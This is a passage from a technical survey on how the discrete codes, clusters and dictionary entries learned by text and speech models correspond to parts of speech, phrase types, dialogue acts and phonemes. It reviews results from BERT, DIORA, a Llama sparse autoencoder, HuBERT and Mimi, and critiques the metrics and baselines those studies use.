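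Neural networks did not help by themselves. The basic neural model scored about the same as the ordinary one and well below Brown clusters. The gains came from giving the model more information. Adding spelling raised V by 0.12, adding preceding words raised it by 0.06, and adding both raised it by 0.18. Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they removed parts of their system. On a development set, V fell from 0.777 to 0.736 without the spelling features, and to 0.726 when a network trained from scratch replaced ELMo.

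How training starts affects the results more than which system is used. When Tran and colleagues drew all initial weights from a very narrow range, the V of their best model fell from 0.717 to 0.617. The best model from He and colleagues fell from 0.741 to 0.697 when it started from random values instead of a trained Gaussian model. Both drops are larger than the 0.024 gap between the two systems.

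Choosing settings by their score on the test text can also inflate results. Tran and colleagues avoided this by not tuning any settings. Zhou and colleagues suspect that some earlier researchers did tune on the test text, and recommend using separate sections of the corpus for training, tuning and testing. With the corpus split this way, their autoencoder had a V of 0.781 on the test section and the invertible model had 0.722.

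All three systems show that unlabelled text contains enough information to recover much of the Penn tagset. The results are weaker evidence about models built for other purposes, because the systems' designers made choices that favour parts of speech. They set the number of clusters to the number of tags, and He et al. trained their word vectors only on immediate neighbours, which makes the vectors reflect grammar more and topic less.

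Such choices had a large effect in Zhou and colleagues' work on ten languages. They used 12 clusters and 12 universal tags, and removed word endings that mark number or gender before computing the suffix features. Without this step, many-to-one accuracy fell from 80.3 to 71.7 percent for Italian and from 81.4 to 73.7 percent for Brazilian Portuguese, because the clusters tended to separate words by number or gender. Number and gender are real grammatical distinctions, but a model that uses two of its 12 clusters for masculine and feminine nouns has one fewer for another part of speech.

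### Phrase types in DIORA

Phrases are harder to test than words because a model must also identify where each phrase begins and ends. DIORA (deep inside-outside recursive autoencoder) builds a vector for every stretch of a sentence by combining the vectors of shorter stretches. It is trained to reconstruct the words of the sentence.

In *Unsupervised Labeled Parsing with Deep Inside-Outside Recursive Autoencoders*, Drozdov, Verga and colleagues (2019) added a codebook to the deep inside-outside recursive autoencoder. They chose 70 codes to match 25 phrase types and 45 parts of speech. The model adds a weighted sum of all 70 code vectors to a phrase's vector instead of replacing that vector with the nearest code, so each phrase has 70 weights and no single code.

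Drozdov and colleagues obtained discrete classes by running k-means on these weights, with as many clusters as phrase types. They labelled each cluster with its most common type and scored the result by F1 over labelled phrases. The columns below show scores for phrase boundaries that human annotators marked and for those that DIORA found itself, all on the standard Wall Street Journal test section.

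| Method | Human boundaries | DIORA's boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Every phrase labelled as a noun phrase | 30.6 | 24.5 |
| K-means on BERT vectors | 41.8 | 38.1 |
| K-means on ELMo vectors | 58.5 | 43.5 |
| DIORA without a codebook | 62.5 | 50.2 |
| DIORA with a codebook, k-means on the weights | 66.4 | 50.4 |
| Highest possible score | 76.3 | 59.7 |

The clusters match phrase types far better than a single label does. The codebook's own contribution is less certain, because it adds 3.9 points with human-annotated boundaries but only 0.2 with DIORA's, which is less than the standard deviation between runs (0.5 to 0.7).

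The scores are also for the k-means clusters, and the individual codes did worse. Drozdov and colleagues trained a version with 25 codes and gave each phrase the code with the largest weight. On sentences of up to ten words, this method labelled just over 60 percent of phrases correctly. They concluded that the codes capture some grammatical patterns, but less well than k-means does.

Only the six most frequent phrase types had clusters of their own. Of the 25 clusters from the short sentences, nine contained mainly noun phrases, five verb phrases, five clauses and four prepositional phrases, and two other types had one cluster each.

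Some of the subdivisions are grammatical. One verb-phrase cluster consists entirely of *to* followed by a verb, and the other four partly follow tense and number. Other subdivisions are semantic. One noun-phrase cluster contains expressions of time, such as *last year*, and another contains phrases that refer to people. The people cluster includes "ms. parks 's mother" but not "mr. noriega 's proposal", although the two phrases have identical part-of-speech tags.

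### Clusters and states inside BERT

BERT has no codebook, so researchers who want discrete units from it must cluster its vectors. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped the last-layer vectors of about 210,000 tokens of news text into 1,000 clusters. They counted a cluster as matching a category if at least 90 percent of the cluster's tokens belonged to that category.

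By this standard, 30 percent of the clusters matched a Penn part-of-speech tag and 23 percent matched a pattern of capitalisation. No other set of categories, including semantic tags and the synonym sets of the dictionary WordNet, matched more than 10 percent. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the share that matched rose to 50 percent. Merging can only raise this share, since a cluster that mixes singular and plural nouns matches the broad noun tag but neither of the fine ones.

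Dalvi and colleagues do not compare the 30 percent with a chance level, but they limit one source of chance agreement by leaving out closed-class words and every word that occurred more than ten times. A cluster of average size, 210 tokens, must therefore contain at least 21 different words, and a random group of 21 words would rarely share a tag. However, the tags came from a classifier built on BERT itself, so the tags and the clusters may contain the same mistakes.

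Human annotators found meaning in many clusters that matched no tag. They looked at 279 clusters and found a common property in 87 percent of them. Of the 174 labels they invented, 152 were semantic and only one was syntactic. Clusters that did match a tag could be narrower than the tag. For example, BERT's vectors separated decimal numbers used for percentages from those used for sums of money, though both have the Penn tag for numbers.

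*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports that 87, 83 and 86 percent of last-layer clusters in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, respectively, matched a single part of speech. These figures are much higher than Dalvi and colleagues' 30 percent, but the results are comparable only if neither set of networks was trained on labelled tags. Training on a labelled task can rearrange a network's last layer around that task's classes, in which case a match reflects the labels rather than what the network learned from raw text.

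The conclusion changes with a stronger baseline. In *Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations*, Fu and Lapata (2022) described BERT's vectors with 2,000 states. They kept BERT fixed and trained a vector for each state so that a sentence's sequence of states would help a small decoder rebuild its words. They applied the same 90 percent threshold to text from online newsgroups, which an automatic parser had tagged.

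| Source of the states | States matching a part of speech | Share of tokens in those states |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the sentence only | 3 | 0.4% |
| Fixed random vectors | 392 | 53.0% |
| BERT's input embeddings | 673 | 65.3% |
| BERT's last layer | 804 | 53.2% |

BERT's last layer produces twice as many matching states as random vectors do, but the matching states cover the same share of tokens in both cases. Fu and Lapata attribute the random result to the decoder, which can learn to rebuild sentences even from arbitrary states. On average, a matching random state covers twice as many tokens as a matching last-layer state, possibly because many random states hold one or two very common words, which pass the 90 percent test easily.

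The last layer's 412 extra matching states are therefore better evidence of grammar than its total coverage. The comparison is slightly biased towards matches because Fu and Lapata kept the training run with the most matching states. They warn against treating unmatched states as failures, because annotators could interpret most of them, including states for business terms and for words with the same stem.

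### Codes for whole utterances

Some dialogue models assign codes to whole utterances. Researchers usually compare these codes with dialogue acts, which describe what a speaker does with an utterance, such as asking a question or making a request.

In *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation* (2018), Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi gave each utterance three symbols with five possible values each, for up to 125 combinations. They trained one model to rebuild the utterance and another to predict the utterances before and after it. They measured homogeneity on two collections of conversations, Switchboard (42 dialogue acts) and DailyDialog (five).

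| Training task | Switchboard: act | Switchboard: topic | DailyDialog: act | DailyDialog: emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the utterance | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Predict its neighbours | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

The training task changed which classes the codes matched. Compared with rebuilding an utterance, predicting its neighbours nearly doubled homogeneity for DailyDialog's five broad acts but lowered it for Switchboard's 42 narrow ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that narrow acts depend more on an utterance's exact words, which the rebuilding model has to preserve. Scores cannot be compared between the two collections because their acts differ in number and definition.

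Zhao and colleagues reported only homogeneity because their training spreads utterances evenly over the codes. A frequent act must then occupy several codes, and they considered it unfair to penalise the model for that. But homogeneity rises with the number of codes, and they gave no score for shuffled codes, so the values near 0.1 for topic and emotion could be mostly chance.

*Unsupervised Dialogue Act Induction using Gaussian Mixtures* (2016), which clusters utterances without neural codes, shows how misleading V-measure can be without a trivial baseline. The best unsupervised method scored 0.412 and a supervised version scored 0.586, but a trivial baseline scored 0.424. That baseline apparently put each utterance in its own cluster, since the paper notes that its completeness approaches zero as the test set grows. It beat the unsupervised method because the test set was small enough for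 V-measure to reward tiny clusters.

### Parts of speech in a sparse autoencoder

Bondielli and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests, on a sparse autoencoder for the language model Llama-3-8B. The autoencoder describes each vector from layer 30, near the model's output, with a few entries from a dictionary of 131,072. The researchers measured how many entries it takes to identify each of the 17 universal tags in the GUM corpus of 252,284 tokens. They did not compute V because the entries do not form a clustering.

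They worked in three steps, using the corpus's training portion of 177,410 tokens:

- For each tag, they trained a classifier to separate its tokens from all others. A penalty on the weights pushed most of them to zero, so the classifier relied on a limited set of entries.
- They ranked the entries by positive weight and kept the smallest group from the top of the list that covered 95 percent of the tag's tokens. An entry covers a token if it is active on it. If the first entry covered 60 percent of determiners, the second another 30 and the third another 6, the group for determiners would have three entries.
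- They pooled the 17 groups and trained a single classifier to choose among all the tags.

The pooled groups contain 498 different entries, or 0.4 percent of the dictionary, and 12 percent of these entries belong to more than one tag. A classifier restricted to them reached a cross-validation accuracy of 0.87, about as good as one using the whole dictionary. Accuracy fell to 0.69 when Bondielli and colleagues replaced half of the entries with random ones, and to 0.24 when they replaced them all.

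The selected entries therefore carry information about parts of speech. But random entries are an easy baseline to beat, because a typical entry in such a large dictionary is rarely active. A fairer comparison would use random entries that are active as often as the selected ones.

A group that covers its own tag may also respond to other tags. On held-out text, each group was active on at least 92 percent of its own tag's tokens, except for symbols (89 percent) and the leftover category X (73 percent). To measure overlap, Bondielli and colleagues defined the distinctiveness of a tag c as

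D(c) = M(c, c) / Σ M(c, c′)

where M(c, c′) is the share of tokens with tag c on which the group for tag c′ is active, and the sum runs over all 17 groups. If only the right group were ever active, D would be 1. If every group were equally active on every token, D would be 1/17, or 0.06.

The mean was 0.27. Since a tag's own group is active about 95 percent of the time, this implies that three or four groups, including the right one, are active on a typical token. Interjections had the lowest value, 0.09, which corresponds to about ten active groups. The chance level of 0.06 is easy to exceed because it assumes that the groups make no distinctions. The result is better evidence against a one-to-one match between tags and groups than for a strong match.

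Some of the overlap follows English grammar and vocabulary. Groups for verbs and nouns overlap on words such as *drink*, and groups for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions overlap on words such as *after* and *since*. Other overlap is unrelated to parts of speech. In short test sentences such as "I saw the cute cat", several entries were active on the pronoun *I*. When Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of the sentence, those entries became active on the number instead, because they were responding to the first position in the text.

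### Word identity and the closed classes

Two controls help explain the classifier's success. The first is a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, in which each word type gets a random tag. In the second, Bondielli and colleagues trained the classifier on Llama's ordinary vectors, from either layer 30 or layer 0 (the word embeddings). Macro F1 in the table is the unweighted average of the tags' F1 scores.

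| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder entries | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The same, with a random tag for each word type | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary vectors, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary vectors, layer 0 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the gap between 0.88 and 0.54 that word identity plays a minor role. The gap shows that the classifier did more than memorise a tag for each word, but 0.54 is still high accuracy for arbitrary labels, so the entries also identify many individual words.

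The embeddings contain no information about the surrounding sentence, yet they do as well as the autoencoder's entries on both measures. This supports a more limited conclusion, because a classifier can identify parts of speech just as accurately from a list of words and their fixed vectors. Bondielli and colleagues argue that the autoencoder's advantage is that it concentrates the information in about one-eighth as many numbers, which researchers can inspect one at a time. They do not claim that it improves tagging. Their controls do not include a network with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the match between entries and parts of speech comes from training.

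Word identity also explains why the closed classes look compact. The group sizes below follow from the paper's published ratios.

| Open class | Entries | Closed class | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 81 | Auxiliary | 28 |
| Adverb | 72 | Pronoun | 20 |
| Proper noun | 60 | Subordinating conjunction | 17 |
| Verb | 52 | Adposition | 16 |
| Interjection | 38 | Numeral | 12 |
| Noun | 34 | Determiner | 11 |
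| | | Particle | 8 |
| | | Coordinating conjunction | 4 |

The group sizes don't establish that Llama represents determiners and conjunctions as more unified grammatical categories than adjectives. A few words account for nearly all coordinating conjunctions, so four entries could cover 95 percent of them with each responding to a single word such as *and*, *or* or *but*, and none responding to conjunctions in general. Adjectives have thousands of forms, so 81 single-word entries could not cover them.

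Bondielli and colleagues make this argument themselves and support it with their test sentences. The active share of the determiner group stayed constant in sentences where the determiner was always *the*, and varied only in sentences that alternated between *a* or *an* and no determiner. They therefore interpret the order of the group sizes mainly as a measure of how varied each class's words are.

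The order in the table also does not hold at every layer. At layer 2, adpositions needed 71 entries and nouns only 12, the reverse of the pattern at layer 30. The total number of entries (530 at layer 2 and 498 at layer 30) and the classifier's accuracy were similar at both layers. The same information about parts of speech is available throughout the network, but the number of entries each tag needs depends on the layer.

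### What context adds

Only scores on the shared Wall Street Journal test can be ranked across these studies. However, several of the studies each compare, within a single design, word vectors that ignore the surrounding sentence with vectors that reflect it.

| Study and vectors | Measure | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, ELMo | V, 45 tags | 0.731 | 0.770 |
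| Drozdov and colleagues, ELMo | F1, phrase types | 53.4 | 58.5 |
| Fu and Lapata, BERT | Tokens in matching states | 65.3% | 53.2% |
| Bondielli and colleagues, Llama | Accuracy, 17 tags | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Context improved three of the four scores, but none by much. Even for phrases, ELMo's context-free vectors for the first and last words scored within about five points of the contextual ones, probably because a phrase that begins with *the* is nearly always a noun phrase. This fits Pimentel and colleagues' estimate that English words without context provide about nine-tenths of the information about their tags. Most of the measured match between units and parts of speech could therefore come from a well-organised vocabulary, like the fixed codes in Bao and colleagues' translation model.

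In Fu and Lapata's study, context increased the number of states that matched a part-of-speech tag but reduced the share of tokens those states covered. Before BERT processes the sentence, a few states hold most of the function words, and these states match a tag easily. In the last layer, the function words spread over many states and mix with the content words around them. For instance, a state for money combines the dollar sign with *cost* and *pay*. The states match parts of speech less well for common words, although they may better describe how those words are used in the sentence.

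Dalvi and colleagues found the clearest benefit from context. In BERT's lower layers, few clusters matched a part of speech, and many grouped words that shared a sequence of letters. The matches appeared mainly in the middle and upper layers. Their sample contained no closed-class words and no word that occurred more than ten times. BERT splits many uncommon words into pieces whose embeddings reflect spelling more than grammar, so the surrounding sentence may be the main source of information about the class of these words. A score that counts every token of running text gives such words little weight.

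## Results from speech models

In speech models, each code covers a fixed slice of time rather than a word, and the length of the slice differs between models. A phoneme lasts about 80 milliseconds on average, so it spans about eight codes in a model with 10-millisecond slices, four in HuBERT (20 milliseconds), and one in the audio compressor Mimi (80 milliseconds).

Counting slices gives long phonemes more weight and also exaggerates the amount of evidence. A steady vowel may get the same code six times in a row, which adds six agreements to the table for one sound. Shuffling the codes over all slices breaks up these runs, so it gives too low a baseline, just as a token shuffle does for repeated words. A fairer baseline would shift the whole code sequence along the recording by a random amount, which keeps the runs but breaks their link with the phonemes. Of the phoneme scores below, only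 those for Mimi have a shuffled baseline.

### Purity and phone-normalised mutual information

Speech researchers often use three scores defined in *HuBERT*. Phone purity is many-to-one accuracy with phonemes as the classes. Cluster purity reverses the roles. It gives each phoneme its most common code and counts the share of frames that have that code. Phone-normalised mutual information, or PNMI, is

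PNMI = I(phoneme; code) / H(phoneme)

PNMI is homogeneity with phonemes as the classes, so splitting a code cannot lower it. If a recording consists of *s* and *m* in equal amounts and a model gives each its own code, phone purity, cluster purity, PNMI and V are all 1. If the model instead spreads each sound evenly over four codes that the other sound does not share, phone purity and PNMI stay at 1, but cluster purity falls to 0.25 and V to 0.5. *Voice Conversion Based Speaker Normalization for Acoustic Unit Discovery* (2021) uses the symmetric score, which equals V, because it falls when a model uses too many codes.

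### HuBERT's codes

HuBERT learns by predicting the cluster numbers of masked frames. The first cluster numbers came from k-means on MFCCs, a standard set of 39 numbers describing the sound in a frame and how it is changing. For a second round of training, HuBERT's designers ran k-means on the network's hidden vectors and used those clusters as the new targets.

| Source of the codes | Number of codes | PNMI |
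|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 50 | 0.23 |
| MFCCs | 100 | 0.24 |
| MFCCs | 500 | 0.28 |
| HuBERT after one round, layer 6 | 500 | 0.64 |
| HuBERT after two rounds, layer 9 | 500 | 0.70 |
| Speech recogniser trained on transcripts | 8,976 | 0.81 |

The MFCC rows serve the same purpose as k-means on the input embeddings of a text model. With 500 codes, HuBERT's layers score more than twice as high as the input features. In text models, however, clusters of word embeddings match parts of speech nearly as well as clusters of vectors that reflect the whole sentence. The comparison is not quite even because word embeddings are learned, whereas MFCCs come from a fixed calculation.

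PNMI also depends on the number of codes. In a separate set of measurements on layer 6, it was about 0.57 with 100 codes and 0.68 with 500. The standard deviation across repeated k-means runs was at most 0.012, but these runs all used the same trained network.

*Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* (Sicherman and Adi, 2023) measured V instead, comparing HuBERT's codes with phonemes on TIMIT and with speakers on LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobooks. The last two columns below are estimates from the paper's phoneme scores, assuming the phonemes have 5 bits of entropy and that the model uses its codes equally often.

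| Codes | V, speakers | V, phonemes | Estimated h, phonemes | Estimated c, phonemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

Treating all codes as equally common is a reasonable approximation. In *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, 250 HuBERT codes had the same entropy as about 230 equally common ones.

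V peaks at 200 codes, and Sicherman and Adi attribute its fall at larger numbers of codes to redundancy among the codes. The estimates support this. The 2,000 codes carry more information about phonemes than the 200 do, but most of the entropy they add is unrelated to phonemes.

With 200 codes, clusters of MFCCs matched speakers (V-measure 0.14) better than phonemes (0.09). After HuBERT's training, the clusters matched phonemes better than speakers and retained only a little information about the speaker.

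### Hidden Markov models and the five-code case

Yeh and Tang (2022), in *Learning Dependencies of Discrete Speech Representations with Neural Hidden Markov Models*, tested whether codes match phonemes better when a model takes the order of the codes into account. They started from VQ-APC (vector-quantized autoregressive predictive coding), in which a recurrent network reads a recording and predicts the sound five frames, or 50 milliseconds, ahead. The prediction passes through one code per frame, and the model treats each code as independent of the others. Yeh and Tang's neural hidden Markov model also makes each code depend on an earlier one, without adding any parameters. They linked codes seven frames apart, about the length of a phoneme.

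They trained both models on the same audiobook recordings and compared the codes with phonemes in recordings of people reading the Wall Street Journal.

| Codes | NMI, VQ-APC | NMI, neural hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.129 | 0.186 |
| 50 | 0.134 | 0.325 |
| 100 | 0.264 | 0.346 |

The hidden Markov model did better at every size. *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation* (2024) reports a similar benefit for HuBERT's vectors, with phone purity about 4 percentage points higher than with k-means.

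With only five codes, Yeh and Tang found that each one corresponded to a broad kind of sound:

- vowels and semivowels, such as *w*;
- closures, the brief silences before the release of sounds such as *p*;
- fricatives, such as *s*;
- nasals, such as *m*;
- silence.

They illustrate this with a single recording from TIMIT, and their NMI suggests that the match is much weaker across a whole corpus. They do not define the NMI's divisor, but even if it is the full phoneme entropy of about 5 bits, the five codes provide only 0.93 bits of information about the phoneme. The codes cannot provide more than that about the broad class, because the phoneme determines the class. If the five classes have about 2 bits of entropy, the codes remove less than half of the uncertainty about them.

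Yeh and Tang also treated every change of code as a phoneme boundary. With five codes, 57 percent of the changes fell within 20 milliseconds of a true boundary. With 100 codes, the changes detected 97 percent of the true boundaries, but only 29 percent of the changes were correct, so most of them happened inside phonemes.

### SpeechTokenizer

Audio codecs compress sound into codes and rebuild it from them. Many use residual vector quantization, in which the first codebook replaces a vector with its nearest entry, the second encodes the remaining difference, and so on. With eight codebooks, each slice of sound gets eight codes.

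*SpeechTokenizer* (2023) describes a codec trained both to rebuild sound and to bring the output of its first codebook closer to HuBERT's vectors. On the TIMIT training set, the first codebook had a PNMI of 0.71, compared with 0.28 for EnCodec, a codec trained only to rebuild sound. More than 600 codes in EnCodec's first codebook went unused, which limits the information that codebook can carry.

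In the same test, 500 HuBERT codes had a PNMI of only 0.43, although *HuBERT* reports 0.64 to 0.70 for the same number of codes on LibriSpeech. It would be odd for a codebook trained to imitate HuBERT to match phonemes so much better than HuBERT does. The recordings, the phoneme labels or the choice of layer probably explain much of the difference, so PNMI values from separate papers are not directly comparable. *Kanade* (2026) compares many speech codecs in one test and reports that k-means codes had the best phoneme scores.

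SpeechTokenizer's later codebooks carry information about the speaker. When the researchers combined one person's codes from the first codebook with another person's codes from later codebooks, the rebuilt speech resembled the second person's voice. The resemblance grew as they used the second person's codes from more of the later codebooks.

### Mimi

Mimi has eight codebooks of 2,048 codes each, and its designers trained the first codebook to imitate WavLM, a network similar to HuBERT. "Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks" compared these codes with phonemes in two sentences that all 630 TIMIT speakers read. The researchers kept only recordings of the most common length, which was 42 codes for the first sentence (58 speakers) and 35 for the second (55 speakers). They labelled each code with the phoneme that filled most of its 80 milliseconds.

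| | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the phoneme, given the code | 0.31 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Uncertainty about the code, given the phoneme | 2.58 bits | 2.63 bits |
| PNMI, first codebook | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| PNMI, shuffled codes | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| PNMI, other seven codebooks | 0.62–0.64 | 0.56–0.67 |

A code in the first codebook nearly always identifies the phoneme, but knowing the phoneme leaves 2.6 bits of uncertainty about the code, equivalent to a choice among about six equally likely codes. The 0.31 bits is probably an average over codes that counts rare codes as much as common ones. A PNMI of 0.84 leaves 16 percent of the uncertainty about the phoneme, which would be about 0.7 bits per slice if the roughly 25 phonemes in the data have slightly over 4 bits of entropy.

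The PNMI of 0.84 is also hard to generalise from. Every speaker read the same words, and the recordings were all the same length, so the tenth code falls on much the same sound for every speaker. Codes that identified only a position in the sentence would also score highly, and shuffling individual codes does not reveal this.

On average, the same phoneme received very different codes in the two sentences. For each of 15 phonemes that occur in both, the researchers measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its codes in one sentence and its codes in the other. This measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 0.69 when they have no codes in common. The average was 0.61, compared with 0.14 when the researchers pooled the codes for each phoneme and divided them at random 1,000 times. The difference was statistically significant for 14 of the 15 phonemes.

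For several phonemes, including *s* and *g*, the divergence equalled its maximum to three decimal places. A table built from the first sentence would be useless for recognising these phonemes in the second. The researchers conclude that the first codebook encodes context-dependent variants of phonemes rather than a stable phoneme inventory. Because they used only two sentences, they could not separate the effect of neighbouring sounds from that of the word or its stress.

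They also conclude from the other seven codebooks' scores that phoneme information is spread throughout the model. These scores have no baselines of their own and could be due to chance. The first sentence provides only 2,436 slices. Random codes spread evenly over 2,048 entries would have a PNMI of about 0.8 on so few slices, because each code would occur only once or twice. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*. They compared Mimi's vectors with the shape of speakers' vocal tracts in MRI recordings. The correlation grew as they added the later codebooks, even when they left out the first.

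The last experiment in the Mimi study altered the codes and measured how many words a speech recogniser then got wrong.

| Version of the recording | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 19.4% |
| Rebuilt by Mimi | 49.3% |
| One code in the first codebook replaced | 49.3% |
| All codes in the first codebook replaced by one code | 70.1% |

The first codebook therefore contributes to intelligibility. However, the experiment used only eight sentences from one speaker. It also does not show that the first codebook matters more than the others, because it did not replace any of them in the same way.

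### What the codes follow instead

Codes often stand for parts of phonemes. Wells, Tang and Richmond (2022), in *Phonetic Analysis of Self-supervised Representations of English Speech*, found that HuBERT tends to represent a sound such as *p* by a sequence of codes, with different codes for the closure and the release. Splitting a phoneme this way lowers completeness even if every code is pure.

Neighbouring sounds also affect how codes correspond to phonemes. Sicherman and Adi rebuilt speech from HuBERT's codes by playing one stored snippet for each code, then transcribed the result automatically. With 100 codes, 57 percent of the characters were wrong. When they chose each snippet by the code and its two neighbours, the error fell to 6 percent. They suggest that one phoneme gets different codes in different contexts. The experiment shows more directly that one code covers different sounds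 in different contexts, but both may be true.

A distinction can also be present in a network's vectors but missing from the codes. In *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, Osakuade and King (2026) studied Mandarin and Yorùbá, in which the pitch of a vowel can change a word's meaning. They trained classifiers to identify vowels and tones, first from the continuous vectors of HuBERT-based networks and then from the codebook vectors of 500 k-means codes.

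| F1 score | Mandarin vowels | Mandarin tones | Yorùbá vowels | Yorùbá tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous vectors | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 500 k-means codes | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 50 codes, then 450 for the remainder | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Osakuade and King's explanation is that vowel identity accounts for much more of the variation in the vectors than tone does. K-means minimises squared distance, so its codes mainly capture the larger differences. The last row supports this explanation. For that row, they assigned each vowel one of 50 codes, subtracted that code's vector and clustered what was left. With vowel identity partly removed, the second set of codes preserved tone better. Adding more ordinary codes helped only slowly, with 5,000 codes raising the score for Mandarin tones to 0.87. K-means codes may therefore match phonemes well largely because phonemes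 strongly shape the vectors, and the codes can miss weaker distinctions that the network has learned.

### Broad classes and individual phonemes

In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023) examined which phonemes share codes. They used the built-in codebooks of wav2vec 2.0, which was trained on English, and XLSR, which was trained on many languages. They counted how often each code occurred for each of 40 phoneme categories in TIMIT.

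The average uncertainty about the code, given the phoneme, was 3.97 bits for wav2vec 2.0 and 3.52 bits for XLSR. Both networks assign two codes to each frame, one from each of two codebooks, so even a perfectly consistent phoneme would have an uncertainty of 1 bit. The codes for vowels varied more than those for consonants (4.28 bits against 3.78 in wav2vec 2.0), which fits the fact that vowel pronunciation varies more with stress, accent and neighbouring sounds.

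Phonemes that people produce in similar ways had similar codes. When Abdullah and colleagues grouped the phonemes by their codes, the first division for XLSR separated obstruents (consonants that block or constrict the airflow) from vowels, nasals and sounds such as *l* and *w*. The first division for wav2vec 2.0 was the same, except that nasals were grouped with the obstruents. At the finest level, *t* paired with *d*, *p* with *b*, and *k* with *g*.

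If most confusions are between similar phonemes, codes should predict the broad class more reliably than the exact phoneme. But V can be higher for either one, depending on the number of codes. For example, a dataset might contain four equally common phonemes, the fricatives *s* and *f* and the nasals *m* and *n*. Two codes that separate fricatives from nasals have a V of 1 against the broad classes and 0.67 against the phonemes. Four codes, one for each phoneme, also identify the broad class perfectly, but they have a V of 0.67 against the broad classes and 1 against the phonemes. Comparing broad classes with phonemes therefore requires homogeneity and completeness for both, and neither Abdullah and colleagues nor Yeh and Tang report them.

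The text results show a similar pattern. More of BERT's clusters matched a part of speech when Dalvi and colleagues merged the tags into nine broad ones, and many clusters were narrower than any tag. In text, the finer divisions often follow meaning, number or gender, while in speech they follow the parts of a sound and its surroundings. A text model can give every *the* the same code only because the input is identical each time, but no two recordings of *s* are identical, so a code that covers many of them must group recordings that differ. A high score on varied speech is therefore stronger evidence of learned categories than the same score on text, provided the recordings do not repeat the same few sentences.

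## From matching a category to meaning and use

A V-measure summarises a table of counts, and a list of example words shows a few of the tokens behind it. Researchers often want to conclude more, for example that a code means something, that the model uses it, or that other models would learn the same grouping. These conclusions need evidence beyond the score.

### Naming a code from its words

The usual way to name a code is to list its most common tokens and look for what they share. A more direct way is to put the code into the model and read the text it generates. Kaiser and Bengio (2018), in *Discrete Autoencoders for Sequence Models*, did this with models that compress a text into a short sequence of codes and reconstruct the text from them. Each code has 16 bits, so there are 65,536 possible codes.

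In their first model, each code covers 32 characters and can also reflect the surrounding text. They picked four codes at random, generated a sentence, then changed some of the codes and generated again.

| Codes | Content of the generated sentence |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Goods are subject to aspects of farm policy |
| 1, 2, 2, 4 | Goods cost "EUR 50.00 per night", stated twice |
| 5, 2, 4, 4 | Bedrooms and living room suites are available |

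Code 2 is in all three sequences, but only one of the sentences mentions a price. So the code doesn't simply mean "EUR 50.00 per night", even though repeating it in the second sequence repeated that phrase. Kaiser and Bengio concluded that the meaning of a code can depend on the codes before it. The third sequence, as printed, differs from the second in two places, so we can't tell which change removed the price.

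They had more success with a second model, in which each code depends only on eight characters. One code produced the word *gallery* in three different sentences, and two others produced *climate* and *itself*. A fourth produced both "countless threat" and "gas threat", so it seems to stand for *threat* after a word that varies. These codes are easier to name mainly because each can cover little more than seven letters and a space. The names also describe spellings, and a code for a spelling is weaker evidence of linguistic knowledge than a code that covers many different nouns.

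Later researchers fitted codebooks to the hidden vectors of existing language models. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained codebooks of 400 vectors to help predict a higher layer's vectors from a lower layer's in BERT, RoBERTa, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They used film reviews labelled positive or negative, online comments labelled toxic or not, and news articles labelled with one of four topics. For each code they measured label purity, the share of its tokens that come from texts with the code's most common label. Label purity does not measure a match with word classes, because the labels describe whole texts.

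Average purity was 0.60 to 0.76 for reviews and comments, where the baseline was 0.50, and 0.35 to 0.47 for news, where it was 0.25. Random codes would match these baselines only if every code had many tokens. Purity is the share of a code's tokens that have its most common label, so small codes can exceed the baseline by chance. With two equally common labels, a random code with five tokens, the fewest the study accepted, has an average purity of 0.69, and one with 100 tokens has 0.54. Tokens from the same text also share its label, so a code that collects words from a few reviews can look pure. Shuffling the labels between whole texts would give a fairer baseline.

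Some codes separate uses of the same word. In RoBERTa, *entertainment* had one code in a negative review and another in a positive review. Negative reviews supplied 91 percent of the first code's tokens, and positive reviews supplied 97 percent of the second's. Labeling both codes "words about entertainment" would miss this difference. Garg and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa already trained to classify these reviews, which may be why the codes separated the two uses.

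### What judges of codes are judging

Garg and colleagues also tested whether people could interpret the codes. For each of 19 sentences from film reviews, they found the word that most influenced the model's prediction and drew a word cloud of the tokens that shared its code. Fourteen people saw only the clouds and guessed whether the model had predicted a positive or negative review. They guessed correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for clouds made by hierarchical clustering.

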